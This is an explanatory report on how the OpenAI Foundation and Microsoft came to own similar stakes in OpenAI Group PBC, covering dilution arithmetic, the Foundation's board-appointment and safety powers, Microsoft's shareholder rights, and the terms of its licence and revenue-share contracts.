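# The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft as near-equal shareholders of OpenAI Group PBC

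## What do the Foundation and Microsoft own, and how did they come to own it?

OpenAI Group PBC is the American company that develops and sells ChatGPT and OpenAI's other artificial intelligence models. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that also controls the company, and Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI since 2019, each own roughly a quarter of it. Their stakes took their present form on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalization, an exchange of old ownership claims for new ones. This gave the Foundation 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%.

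The stated mission of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft is a listed company with its own shareholders and does not share this mission. It also has contracts to supply OpenAI with computing power and to use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2026) announced amendments to these contracts in April 2026.

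### Shares, directors and duties

An ordinary share is a portion of a company's ownership and carries a proportional claim on its value. Whoever owns 26% of the ordinary shares would receive 26% of any dividend, and 26% of what remained for shareholders if someone bought the whole company. Shares usually also carry votes, which shareholders use to elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and make the largest decisions. At OpenAI Group, however, the power to appoint directors comes with special Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Microsoft has no say in those appointments, even though its stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's.

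Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty on behalf of others. In a conventional American corporation, they owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, and in practice they try to increase the value of the shares over time. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose and to the public who should benefit from it. A state's attorney general can sue them if they neglect that purpose.

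OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a requirement to advance the mission and consider everyone with an interest in the business. Critics of the restructuring have less faith in this form of company. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, points out that a typical PBC's directors need only balance the mission against shareholders' interests. They have wide latitude in how they do so. The two attorneys general obtained a stricter rule for OpenAI Group, whose directors may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions.

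Under these duties, the Foundation's directors must use its shares for the mission, even where another use would make the shares worth more. Microsoft's directors have no duty to pursue OpenAI's mission and can judge the investment by how it benefits Microsoft.

Despite its change of name, the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity rather than a "private foundation" under American tax law, for reasons Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. A private foundation typically gets its money from one donor or family, and the law restricts the businesses it may own.

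### The capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but by 2021 it had received $133 million. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell investors a share of future profits and offer employees something like stock.

The subsidiary was unusual because a nonprofit fully controlled it and its investors' profits were capped. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the partnership and the operating company beneath it. Most of the nonprofit's directors could not hold a financial stake in the partnership. The cap was initially 100 times the amount invested, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything the business earned after all investors had reached their caps would go to the nonprofit.

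Before the restructuring, the nonprofit held direct equity, which Not For Private Gain put at about 2% based on press reports from 2023, and the right to all profits above the caps. That right would have been worth little if OpenAI had become a merely successful software company, but more than everything the investors owned if AGI had produced the enormous profits that OpenAI's founders thought possible.

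The nonprofit later gave up its right to whatever remained after capped investors were paid, and received 26% of the ordinary shares in a company without caps. To compare the two, let *C* be the total that all capped investors could receive and *V* the total that the business eventually pays out. Leaving aside the 2%, the old right would have paid nothing while *V* was below *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. The shares pay 0.26*V* at every level. The two amounts are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which gives *V* = *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. The shares pay more only if *V* is below that point. This leaves out later dilution, which lowers the 26%, and the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold.

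OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied by 2025, so nobody outside the company can state the crossing point in dollars. Later investors may have accepted caps lower than the original hundredfold cap.

### How Microsoft got in

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI moved its services onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft put in another $2 billion through 2022. In January 2023 it announced a further $10 billion over several years, valuing OpenAI at $29 billion. OpenAI was to spend a significant part of that money on Azure. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) describes the early arrangement as a trade of computing power for profit shares.

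Microsoft received a non-voting minority interest in the operating company. It reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. Its later 27% stake isn't directly comparable, because that is a share of the whole company's equity with no cap on its value, whereas the 49% was a claim on profits within the capped structure.

Microsoft also paid the money more slowly than the announcements suggest. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, it reported total funding commitments of $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by the end of that month. The stake it received in return was worth about $135 billion at the restructuring, a little more than ten times the full commitment.

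### The bargain of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing its capped-profit structure, which it considered an obstacle to raising the money it needed. The for-profit business would have become a PBC that ran itself. The nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares and spent its wealth on health care, education and science.

In January 2025, press reports put the proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was about 9% to 19% of the company, based on the reported $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money and the $157 billion valuation from its last completed funding round. Former employees, charity lawyers and others objected to both the price and the loss of control. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, though it still intended to abolish the profit caps.

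OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. Fortune reported that Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI restricted how OpenAI could raise capital, and that the negotiations had strained their relationship. The two companies reached a provisional agreement in September 2025. OpenAI said in a statement on the planned structure that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, more than three times the January figure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions set out in their agreements with OpenAI.

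Whether 26% was a fair price for the nonprofit's old rights is still disputed. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously. Not For Private Gain welcomed the increase from January but declined to call the outcome fair. It would be satisfied if the shares and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old equity and the above-cap profits, using the projections OpenAI had shown investors. Otherwise, in its view, the public had lost money that OpenAI had promised it. The critics could not check this because OpenAI had published neither the caps nor the number of shares the warrant could yield. The board's advisers presumably saw both, but outsiders cannot verify the board's conclusion.

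### The split on 28 October 2025

OpenAI gave the division of ownership at the close of the restructuring as follows:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The value in the last row follows from the other two. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, as does a 27% stake worth $135 billion.

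OpenAI (2025), in a joint statement with Microsoft, gave Microsoft's percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis". This means it was calculated as if all securities that can be converted into ordinary shares, and all shares promised to employees but not yet issued, were already ordinary shares. This is usually the most cautious way to state a stake, since it divides a holder's shares by the largest plausible total.

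According to the joint statement, Microsoft would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Its stake was instead diluted to 27%, because issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If the new shares make up a fraction *d* of the enlarged company, each existing shareholder keeps (1 − *d*) of their old percentage. To go from 32.5% to 27%, *d* must be about 17%.

OpenAI did not name the rounds, but two fit. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, which gave that round's investors about 4.2% of the company. In April 2025 it raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which gave investors about 13.3%. Diluting Microsoft's 32.5% stake by both rounds leaves almost exactly 27% (32.5% × 0.958 × 0.867). The match is closer than expected, because the calculation omits Microsoft's own investment in both rounds, which would have offset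 some of the dilution, and share grants to employees, which would have added to it. Still, the two rounds account for most of the gap without any change in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Foundation and Microsoft own similar percentages of OpenAI, but they may not be entitled to similar amounts if it is wound up. OpenAI says that all holders now own the same type of traditional stock. Microsoft, however, tells its own investors that its liquidation rights and priorities, which determine what it would receive and in what order, differ from its ownership percentage. It uses a special accounting method for that reason, but doesn't specify the priorities in its note on the investment. Investors in young companies commonly hold convertible shares that let them take their original money back first in a bad outcome, or convert to ordinary shares in a good one. Suppose, purely as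 an illustration, that Microsoft had a first claim to $13 billion and that a wound-up OpenAI had $20 billion left for shareholders. Microsoft would take $13 billion, rather than the $5.4 billion that a 27% share would give it. Such a right hardly matters while a company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the percentages are then a good guide to what each holder owns.

### Dilution since the restructuring

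In March 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round that valued it at $852 billion, including the new money. Since then, lower figures for the two stakes have circulated: 22.5% for the Foundation and 23.3% for Microsoft, with everyone else holding 54.2%.

We can use the dilution rule to check whether these figures are consistent. For the Foundation, 22.5 divided by 26 is 0.865, so *d* is about 13.5%. For Microsoft, 23.3 divided by 27 is 0.863, so *d* is about 13.7%. Rounding in the original 26% and 27% could account for the difference. At a valuation of $852 billion, a *d* of 13.5% corresponds to about $115 billion of new shares.

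Microsoft's filings suggest a slower decline. Microsoft still reported a stake of approximately 27% as of 31 March 2026, the end of the month in which the round closed. Its annual report gives approximately 25% as of 30 June. A fall from 27% to 25% means a *d* of about 7.4%. If the Foundation's stake shrank in the same proportion, it was about 24% on 30 June.

| Date or source | Foundation | Microsoft | Everyone else |
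|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025, OpenAI | 26% | about 27% | 47% |
| 31 March 2026, Microsoft | not given | about 27% | not given |
| 30 June 2026, Microsoft | about 24% (calculated) | about 25% | about 51% (calculated) |
| Figures circulating in 2026 | 22.5% | 23.3% | 54.2% |

Several things could explain the gap between 25% and 23.3%. Microsoft rounds its figure. It also warns that it may record such investments up to three months late when it lacks timely information, so its June accounts may not reflect every share OpenAI had issued by then. The two figures may also be based on different share counts. The joint statement of October 2025 used an as-converted *diluted* basis, while the annual report uses only the term "as-converted", which could leave out shares that OpenAI had promised but not issued. Siegler, who tried in March 2026 to calculate the large technology companies' stakes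 in the AI developers, warned that his numbers were imperfect because there had been so many funding rounds and kinds of instrument.

The annual report deserves more weight than the circulating figures because Microsoft is accountable to regulators and shareholders for its contents. But the lower pair of figures is arithmetically sound and may better describe the fully diluted position. In the second half of 2026, the Foundation probably owned between 22% and 24% of OpenAI Group, and Microsoft between 23% and 25%.

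The stakes stay nearly equal on either set of figures because new shares multiply both percentages by the same (1 − *d*). The ratio between them stays at 27 to 26 however many funding rounds OpenAI holds, and the gap narrows from 1 percentage point to about 0.87 after a dilution of 13.5%. If OpenAI later issued new shares that made up 20% of the company after the issue, stakes of 22.5% and 23.3% would fall to 18.0% and 18.6%.

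The ratio would change only if either shareholder bought or sold shares, or if the Foundation received more under its warrant. Microsoft does not seem to have bought enough to change the ratio much. It reported the same $13 billion of total commitments in March and June 2026, and its percentage stake fell between the two reports.

The Foundation and Microsoft together owned 53% of OpenAI Group in October 2025. By June 2026, dilution had reduced their combined stake to about 49%, or about 46% on the lower figures, making employees and other investors the majority owners.

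### What the stakes are worth

When a company sells new shares at a fair price, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it, but their holdings keep their value. Suppose a company is worth *V* before a funding round and new investors put in *I*. The company is then worth *V* + *I*, and the new investors own *d* = *I*/(*V* + *I*) of it. A holder who owned a fraction *s* before the round now owns *s*(1 − *d*) of the company, which is worth *sV*, the same as before. Existing holders lose money if the company sells new shares too cheaply, and gain if it sells them for more than the old shares had seemed to be worth.

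OpenAI's existing shareholders have gained a great deal. If the new shares issued in early 2026 made up 13.5% of the company, the older shares were together worth about $737 billion, up from $500 billion in October 2025. On that assumption, the Foundation's percentage fell by more than an eighth, but the value of its shares rose from $130 billion to about $192 billion. Microsoft's shares rose from $135 billion to about $199 billion. Microsoft's annual report implies higher percentages for both, which would make the Foundation's shares worth about $205 billion and Microsoft's about $213 billion.

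The same effect appears in Microsoft's accounts, but it is smaller because they follow the book value of OpenAI's assets rather than the price investors pay for its shares. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI produced net losses of $1.5 billion in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025. In the following year they produced a net gain of $6.5 billion. Microsoft attributes this mainly to a "dilution gain" from the restructuring, after which it owned a smaller share of a company with more assets on its books.

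The best evidence of the Foundation's holdings is its tax return for 2025, which the New York Times obtained and reported on in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures from that report. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation had about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The 26% stake that OpenAI had announced in October did not include those rights, which are presumably the warrant. If the $140.2 billion represents 26% of the company, OpenAI Group was worth about $539 billion, 8% more than two months earlier.

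The Foundation's total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University, the Gates Foundation and the Lilly Endowment. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand. During the year it awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, or about 0.025% of what it owned at the year's end.

These values are estimates, and no one has tested them by trying to sell a quarter of the company. OpenAI Group's shares do not trade on an exchange. Their price comes from private funding rounds, in which a few investors buy a small part of the company. Everyone else estimates the value of larger stakes by multiplying that price by the number of shares. The $26.8 billion is even less certain, since it is a current estimate of the value of shares that the Foundation may never receive.

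The Foundation also depends far more on that one price than Microsoft does. If OpenAI Group's value fell by half from its March 2026 level, each would lose roughly $100 billion on paper. The Foundation would lose about half of its assets, while Microsoft would lose less than the $133.7 billion it earned in profit in the year to June 2026.

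## What can each of them decide at OpenAI Group?

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through the company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, which OpenAI filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025, and through OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This control does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which California did not oppose the restructuring, and Delaware obtained nearly identical terms in a separate statement. Microsoft has the rights of a large shareholder, most of which matter only if other shareholders vote the same way.

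### Choosing the directors

Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps its sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds Class N shares. It can also remove directors, and OpenAI says it can do so at any time. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares.

The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, trace this power to a clause in the charter. As long as the Foundation owns one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in any election of directors. Class B common shares seem to carry votes too, since the memorandum treats them as shares that vote on directors, but their holders cannot outvote the Foundation. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the charter authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares. The one share above the round number is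 probably the Class N share.

Dilution therefore leaves this power intact. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 5%, it would still choose every director.

The Foundation has less direct control over the chief executive, whom the directors appoint. Bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the directors who are not employees to agree before OpenAI Group can dismiss its chief executive, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which was summarising an analysis by David Schizer. Schizer is a Columbia law professor who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. On a board with eight outside directors, six would have to agree, so three could keep Altman in his job. The Foundation could replace those three, but that would take longer and attract more attention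 than a single vote.

The old nonprofit also managed the business, but the Foundation cannot directly instruct OpenAI Group on its products, prices or spending. Not For Private Gain describes this as a significant downgrade. Outside safety and security, the Foundation mostly has to influence the company by choosing who runs it and refusing certain changes.

### Six changes that need the Foundation's approval

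While the Foundation holds Class N shares, OpenAI Group needs its prior written approval to do any of the following:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of the charter that states the mission
- sell material assets, or enter a merger or sale that the charter treats as a liquidation
- issue more Class N shares
- issue or create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B shares
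- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares

Several of these approvals protect the Foundation's power over the board. Without them, OpenAI Group's directors could propose a new class of shares with enough votes to outweigh the Class N shares, and the other shareholders might agree. The approvals are only vetoes, so the Foundation can block a sale of the company but cannot arrange one without OpenAI Group's board.

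The Foundation must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to some changes, including a change of control, a change to the mission and any material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The California agreement requires the same notice for moving either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but it gives the state time to ask a court to intervene.

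A stock market listing could test these protections. OpenAI has filed confidentially for an initial public offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Not For Private Gain (2026) found no amendments to the charter by September 2026, but asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers would survive a listing. Formally, nobody can remove those powers without the Foundation's consent, but the Foundation's board could give it if it decided that a listing on investors' terms would serve the mission.

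### The mission-only rule

A PBC's directors ordinarily balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or only a fifth. A court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

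On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter replaces this test with a stricter rule that the attorneys general obtained, under which directors "must solely consider the Mission". Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties by following this rule, and shareholders cannot hold them liable for doing so.

Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first year, but the directors believe criminals could use it to break into hospital computers. Under the ordinary balancing test, they could weigh the revenue against the danger and decide to release the model. Under the mission-only rule, they must ignore the revenue, but they could still consider the good the model would do, because the mission is about benefiting humanity.

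The rule does not entirely keep money out of the discussion. A director might argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead serves the mission. A director who sincerely believed this could comply with the rule and reach the same decision as one who cared only about profit, and a court would find it hard to tell the two apart.

The operating agreement of OpenAI's previous company put the charitable mission above all else, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025. The new charter keeps that priority only for safety and security.

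Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum includes all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, but does not otherwise define the term. Fried and Reiter expect that such issues will arise in many AI projects and that, as a result, directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. Not For Private Gain is less confident, because OpenAI has not published its own interpretation, and regrets that the rule does not expressly cover other conflicts, such as those over lobbying. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a dangerous model, but it may not cover a decision to buy more computing power and train models faster, even though that could affect safety just as much.

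### The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The memorandum counts every committee decision as a safety and security issue, so once the committee orders a halt, the mission-only rule also applies to OpenAI Group's directors. The directors cannot lawfully resist the halt on the ground that it would cost shareholders money.

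The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. The current chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. This arrangement is meant to ensure that at least one person knows what the company is doing but owes it no duty as a director. Most of the Foundation's other directors serve on both boards.

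Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can fully judge how strong the committee is, because neither the approval contract nor the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority is public. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before materially changing that authority, but it does not have to tell the public. The committee does use its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice.

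### Microsoft's votes and its right to sue

Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the nonprofit's board in November 2023, after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, but gave up that right in July 2024. Fried and Reiter mention no Microsoft director, observer or veto in their account of the 2025 structure. A private shareholders' agreement could contain such a right, but it could not let Microsoft appoint a director itself, because only the Foundation can do that.

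Microsoft can vote on the matters that Delaware law puts to shareholders, such as mergers and most charter amendments. A merger normally needs a majority of the voting shares. Assuming one vote per share, Microsoft's 25% could not block a merger that the Foundation and the other shareholders supported. The Foundation could veto a merger even if Microsoft and all the other shareholders wanted it.

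Microsoft could have more power when shareholders vote by class. Delaware law gives each class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would worsen that class's rights. OpenAI Group's charter authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares, the kind that investors in private companies usually hold, in several series. If Microsoft holds most of one series, it may be able to block changes to the rights of that series. That power would protect the terms of its investment but give it no say over releases or directors.

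Microsoft can also bring a claim that OpenAI Group's directors failed to balance the three interests properly. Under Delaware's PBC law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of an unlisted PBC can do this. Microsoft easily meets that threshold, but few others do, because 2% of OpenAI Group is worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. After a listing, a shareholder would need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so thousands of investors could bring the same claim.

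Such a claim would be hard to win. If the directors had halted a release for safety reasons, they could point to the charter, which forbids them from considering shareholders' profits. In other disputes, Microsoft would have to prove that the directors were uninformed, had a personal interest, or made a choice that no sensible person would approve. Fried and Reiter add that directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay damages even if they lost. Microsoft could also sue over ordinary corporate misconduct, such as directors enriching themselves at the company's expense, but so could shareholders with much smaller stakes.

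The blogger jeanne-s (2026) points out that the shareholders who can sue a PBC for neglecting its mission have strong financial reasons not to. This is true of Microsoft and of SoftBank, another large investor. But the Foundation also owns more than the 2% needed to sue, and it has a duty to the mission. It could sue, though replacing the directors would be quicker.

### The two-thirds vote to remove a director

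Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to one-third of the full board in any twelve months. This is the one power over the board that they could use directly against the Foundation's wishes.

Published accounts of this clause differ on whose shares count. Fried and Reiter say it requires two-thirds of the voting power of shares the Foundation does not own. Not For Private Gain describes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders, and counts the Foundation's 26% among the shares that could be voted against a removal. The accounts may differ because the clause excludes the Class N shares but not the Foundation's ordinary ones. The difference is large enough to justify working out both versions.

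This calculation assumes that every ordinary share has one vote and that the Foundation opposes the removal. In October 2025, the Foundation owned 26%, Microsoft 27% and everyone else 47%. If all ordinary shares count, removal takes 66.7% of the total. If Microsoft voted for removal, the other shareholders would have to supply 39.7 of their 47 percentage points, or 84% of their shares. Without Microsoft, they could not succeed even if they all agreed.

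If the Foundation's shares do not count, the total falls to 74% of the company, and two-thirds of that is 49.3%. Microsoft would then need only 22.3 percentage points from the other shareholders, or 48% of their shares. The others hold 47%, so they would still fall just short without Microsoft.

The table repeats this calculation with the stakes implied by Microsoft's June 2026 accounts (24%, 25% and 51%) and with the lower figures that circulated in 2026 (22.5%, 23.3% and 54.2%). The last two columns show the proportion of the other holders' shares needed for the removal.

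| Stakes used | Shares that count | Votes needed, as % of company | With Microsoft | Without Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All ordinary shares | 66.7% | 84% | impossible |
| October 2025 | All except the Foundation's | 49.3% | 48% | impossible |
| June 2026 | All ordinary shares | 66.7% | 82% | impossible |
| June 2026 | All except the Foundation's | 50.7% | 50% | 99% |
| Lower 2026 figures | All ordinary shares | 66.7% | 80% | impossible |
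| Lower 2026 figures | All except the Foundation's | 51.7% | 52% | 95% |

If Fried and Reiter's reading is correct, Microsoft could block any removal by itself in October 2025, because it held more than a third of the shares that counted. By mid-2026 it had probably lost that ability, though the figures are rounded and it may still have had it in June. In practice little has changed, because the other holders would have to vote almost unanimously to remove anyone without Microsoft's support.

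If the Not For Private Gain reading is correct, a removal will need Microsoft's support until the Foundation and Microsoft together own less than a third of the company. Based on the lower 2026 figures, OpenAI would have to issue new shares equal to about 27% of the enlarged company to bring their combined stake that low. The Foundation, with 22.5% of the votes, could block a removal if holders of another 11% joined it or did not vote.

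The other shareholders are also unlikely to all vote together. In March 2026, jeanne-s estimated that employees held 25% of OpenAI Group and SoftBank 11%, which would leave about 11% for other investors. Microsoft, SoftBank and those investors would together have 49%, just under the 49.3% that the easier version required in October 2025, so they would need some employees' votes. Under the harder version, they would need about 18 of the employees' 25 percentage points. In 2023, nearly all employees sided with Altman against the nonprofit's board.

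These figures are only a guide to voting power. The October percentages count shares that OpenAI has promised but not issued, and nobody can vote with those yet. If most of them belong to employees, employees have a smaller share of the votes than their 25% stake, and Microsoft and the Foundation have a larger share than their stakes. Some classes of stock may also carry no vote, or more than one vote per share.

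Even a successful vote to remove directors would achieve little. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation could immediately appoint three more with the same views. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power is weak. Not For Private Gain takes it more seriously, because shareholders could use it against directors they thought too devoted to the mission. The threat of public dismissal might make some directors more cautious about opposing investors. But shareholders could not take over the board this way unless the Foundation stopped filling the seats with its own choices.

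### What the Foundation owes the other shareholders

Delaware law generally lets shareholders vote in their own interests, but a controlling shareholder owes fiduciary duties to the company and the other shareholders. Without those duties, it could use its power to take value from them.

Senate Bill 21, which changed Delaware corporate law in March 2025, defines who counts as a controlling shareholder. A shareholder qualifies if it has a majority of the votes for directors, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's. The Foundation is therefore a controlling shareholder through its Class N shares, even though it owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group. Microsoft is not, because it cannot choose the board and has less than a third of the votes.

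The new definition's one-third minimum also protects Microsoft. Before 2025, Delaware courts could find that a shareholder with a smaller stake controlled a company in practice. In 2018, for example, a judge let Tesla's shareholders pursue a claim that Musk controlled the company with 22.1% of its shares. Someone might have made a similar argument about Microsoft, which has a comparable stake in OpenAI Group and also supplies much of its computing power, but the minimum now rules that out.

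The Foundation's duties matter most when it receives something that other shareholders do not. For instance, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free access to the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation demanded a tenth of OpenAI Group's computing power for its own projects, Microsoft could argue that the Foundation was using its control to take a valuable resource at the other shareholders' expense.

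Under the amended law, OpenAI Group could protect most such arrangements from challenge by having a committee of disinterested directors approve them, or by winning a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. Otherwise, the Foundation might have to show that the arrangement was fair. A disinterested committee would be hard to form because so many of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. In a shareholder vote, Microsoft would hold roughly a third of the eligible shares, giving it much more influence than it has over the choice of directors.

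A decision to halt a release for safety reasons is different because OpenAI Group's charter puts the mission first on safety matters. Fried and Reiter accept that a controlling shareholder can owe duties when it blocks a company's actions, but a halt that serves the mission also serves the company's interests as the charter defines them. Even on other matters, the balancing test would let the Foundation put the mission ahead of profit. The 2025 law also frees controlling shareholders from paying damages for mere carelessness, so Microsoft would need evidence of disloyalty or bad faith, for example, that the Foundation had imposed a supposed safety measure for its own financial benefit.

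### Why the attorneys general can act against only one of them

State attorneys general enforce the duties of a charity's directors because the public cannot easily do so. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

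The attorneys general could take the Foundation's directors to court for appointing, or failing to remove, OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission. They could also act if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. California can separately enforce the memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group executives must be available at least quarterly.

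The effect of these powers depends on how willing the states are to use them. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state does not often intervene over a company's charter, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. Delaware had to hire an outside law firm and financial analysts for its talks with OpenAI. Both states also had more leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI wanted them not to object. They would now have to discover a breach and prove it in court, although regular meetings should make that easier than under the old structure.

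The attorneys general have no similar power over Microsoft, which is not a charity or a party to the California memorandum. That memorandum binds only the attorney general and OpenAI. The states can enforce competition and consumer law against Microsoft, as they can against any company, but they cannot hold it to OpenAI's mission. If Microsoft voted to remove a director for being too cautious about releases, the attorneys general could only press the Foundation to appoint another cautious director.

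## What does Microsoft hold besides its shares?

Under its contracts with OpenAI Group, Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology, collects part of its revenue, sells it cloud computing and gets its products first. Microsoft cannot choose the company's directors, but the contracts bind whichever directors the Foundation appoints. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms at least three times between the start of 2025 and April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The current terms come from the revisions of 28 October 2025 (the day of the restructuring) and 27 April 2026.

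The table compares them. An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| Claim | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Licence to research methods | Until AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
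| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A percentage of revenue until AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| OpenAI's purchases of Azure services | $250 billion on top of earlier orders | No change announced |
| Sale of OpenAI's products on other clouds | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |

### The licence

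The licence lets Microsoft earn money from OpenAI's models without paying to develop them. Microsoft can build the models into Copilot, its AI assistant, and sell access to them through Azure. It used to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from the models it resold on Azure. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models in exchange for ending those payments. It now has more competition for these sales but keeps all the revenue.

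Microsoft can also modify what it licenses. Microsoft told investors on its April 2026 earnings call that it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to evaluate its products and lower their running costs. One example was Researcher, a Copilot tool that now adjusts how much it reasons based on the complexity of the request.

A separate part of the licence covers research, which OpenAI defines as the confidential methods it uses to develop models and systems. This category includes models intended only for research or internal use, so Microsoft may have rights to models that OpenAI does not release to the public. It excludes model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those after its research rights end. The licence does not cover OpenAI's future consumer hardware.

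The loss of exclusivity in April 2026 did not reduce Microsoft's own access. It allowed OpenAI to license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors.

### The revenue share

OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, which SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, puts at 20%. At that rate, Microsoft receives $4 from a $20 ChatGPT subscription.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the cap without giving its size. The Information reported in May 2026 that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters, in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, could not immediately verify the figure. If the figure is right and the revenue share is 20%, payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue that counts towards the cap. OpenAI would reach that total before the end of 2030 if its revenue averaged more than about $41 billion a year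 from May 2026, or sooner if payments from before April also count.

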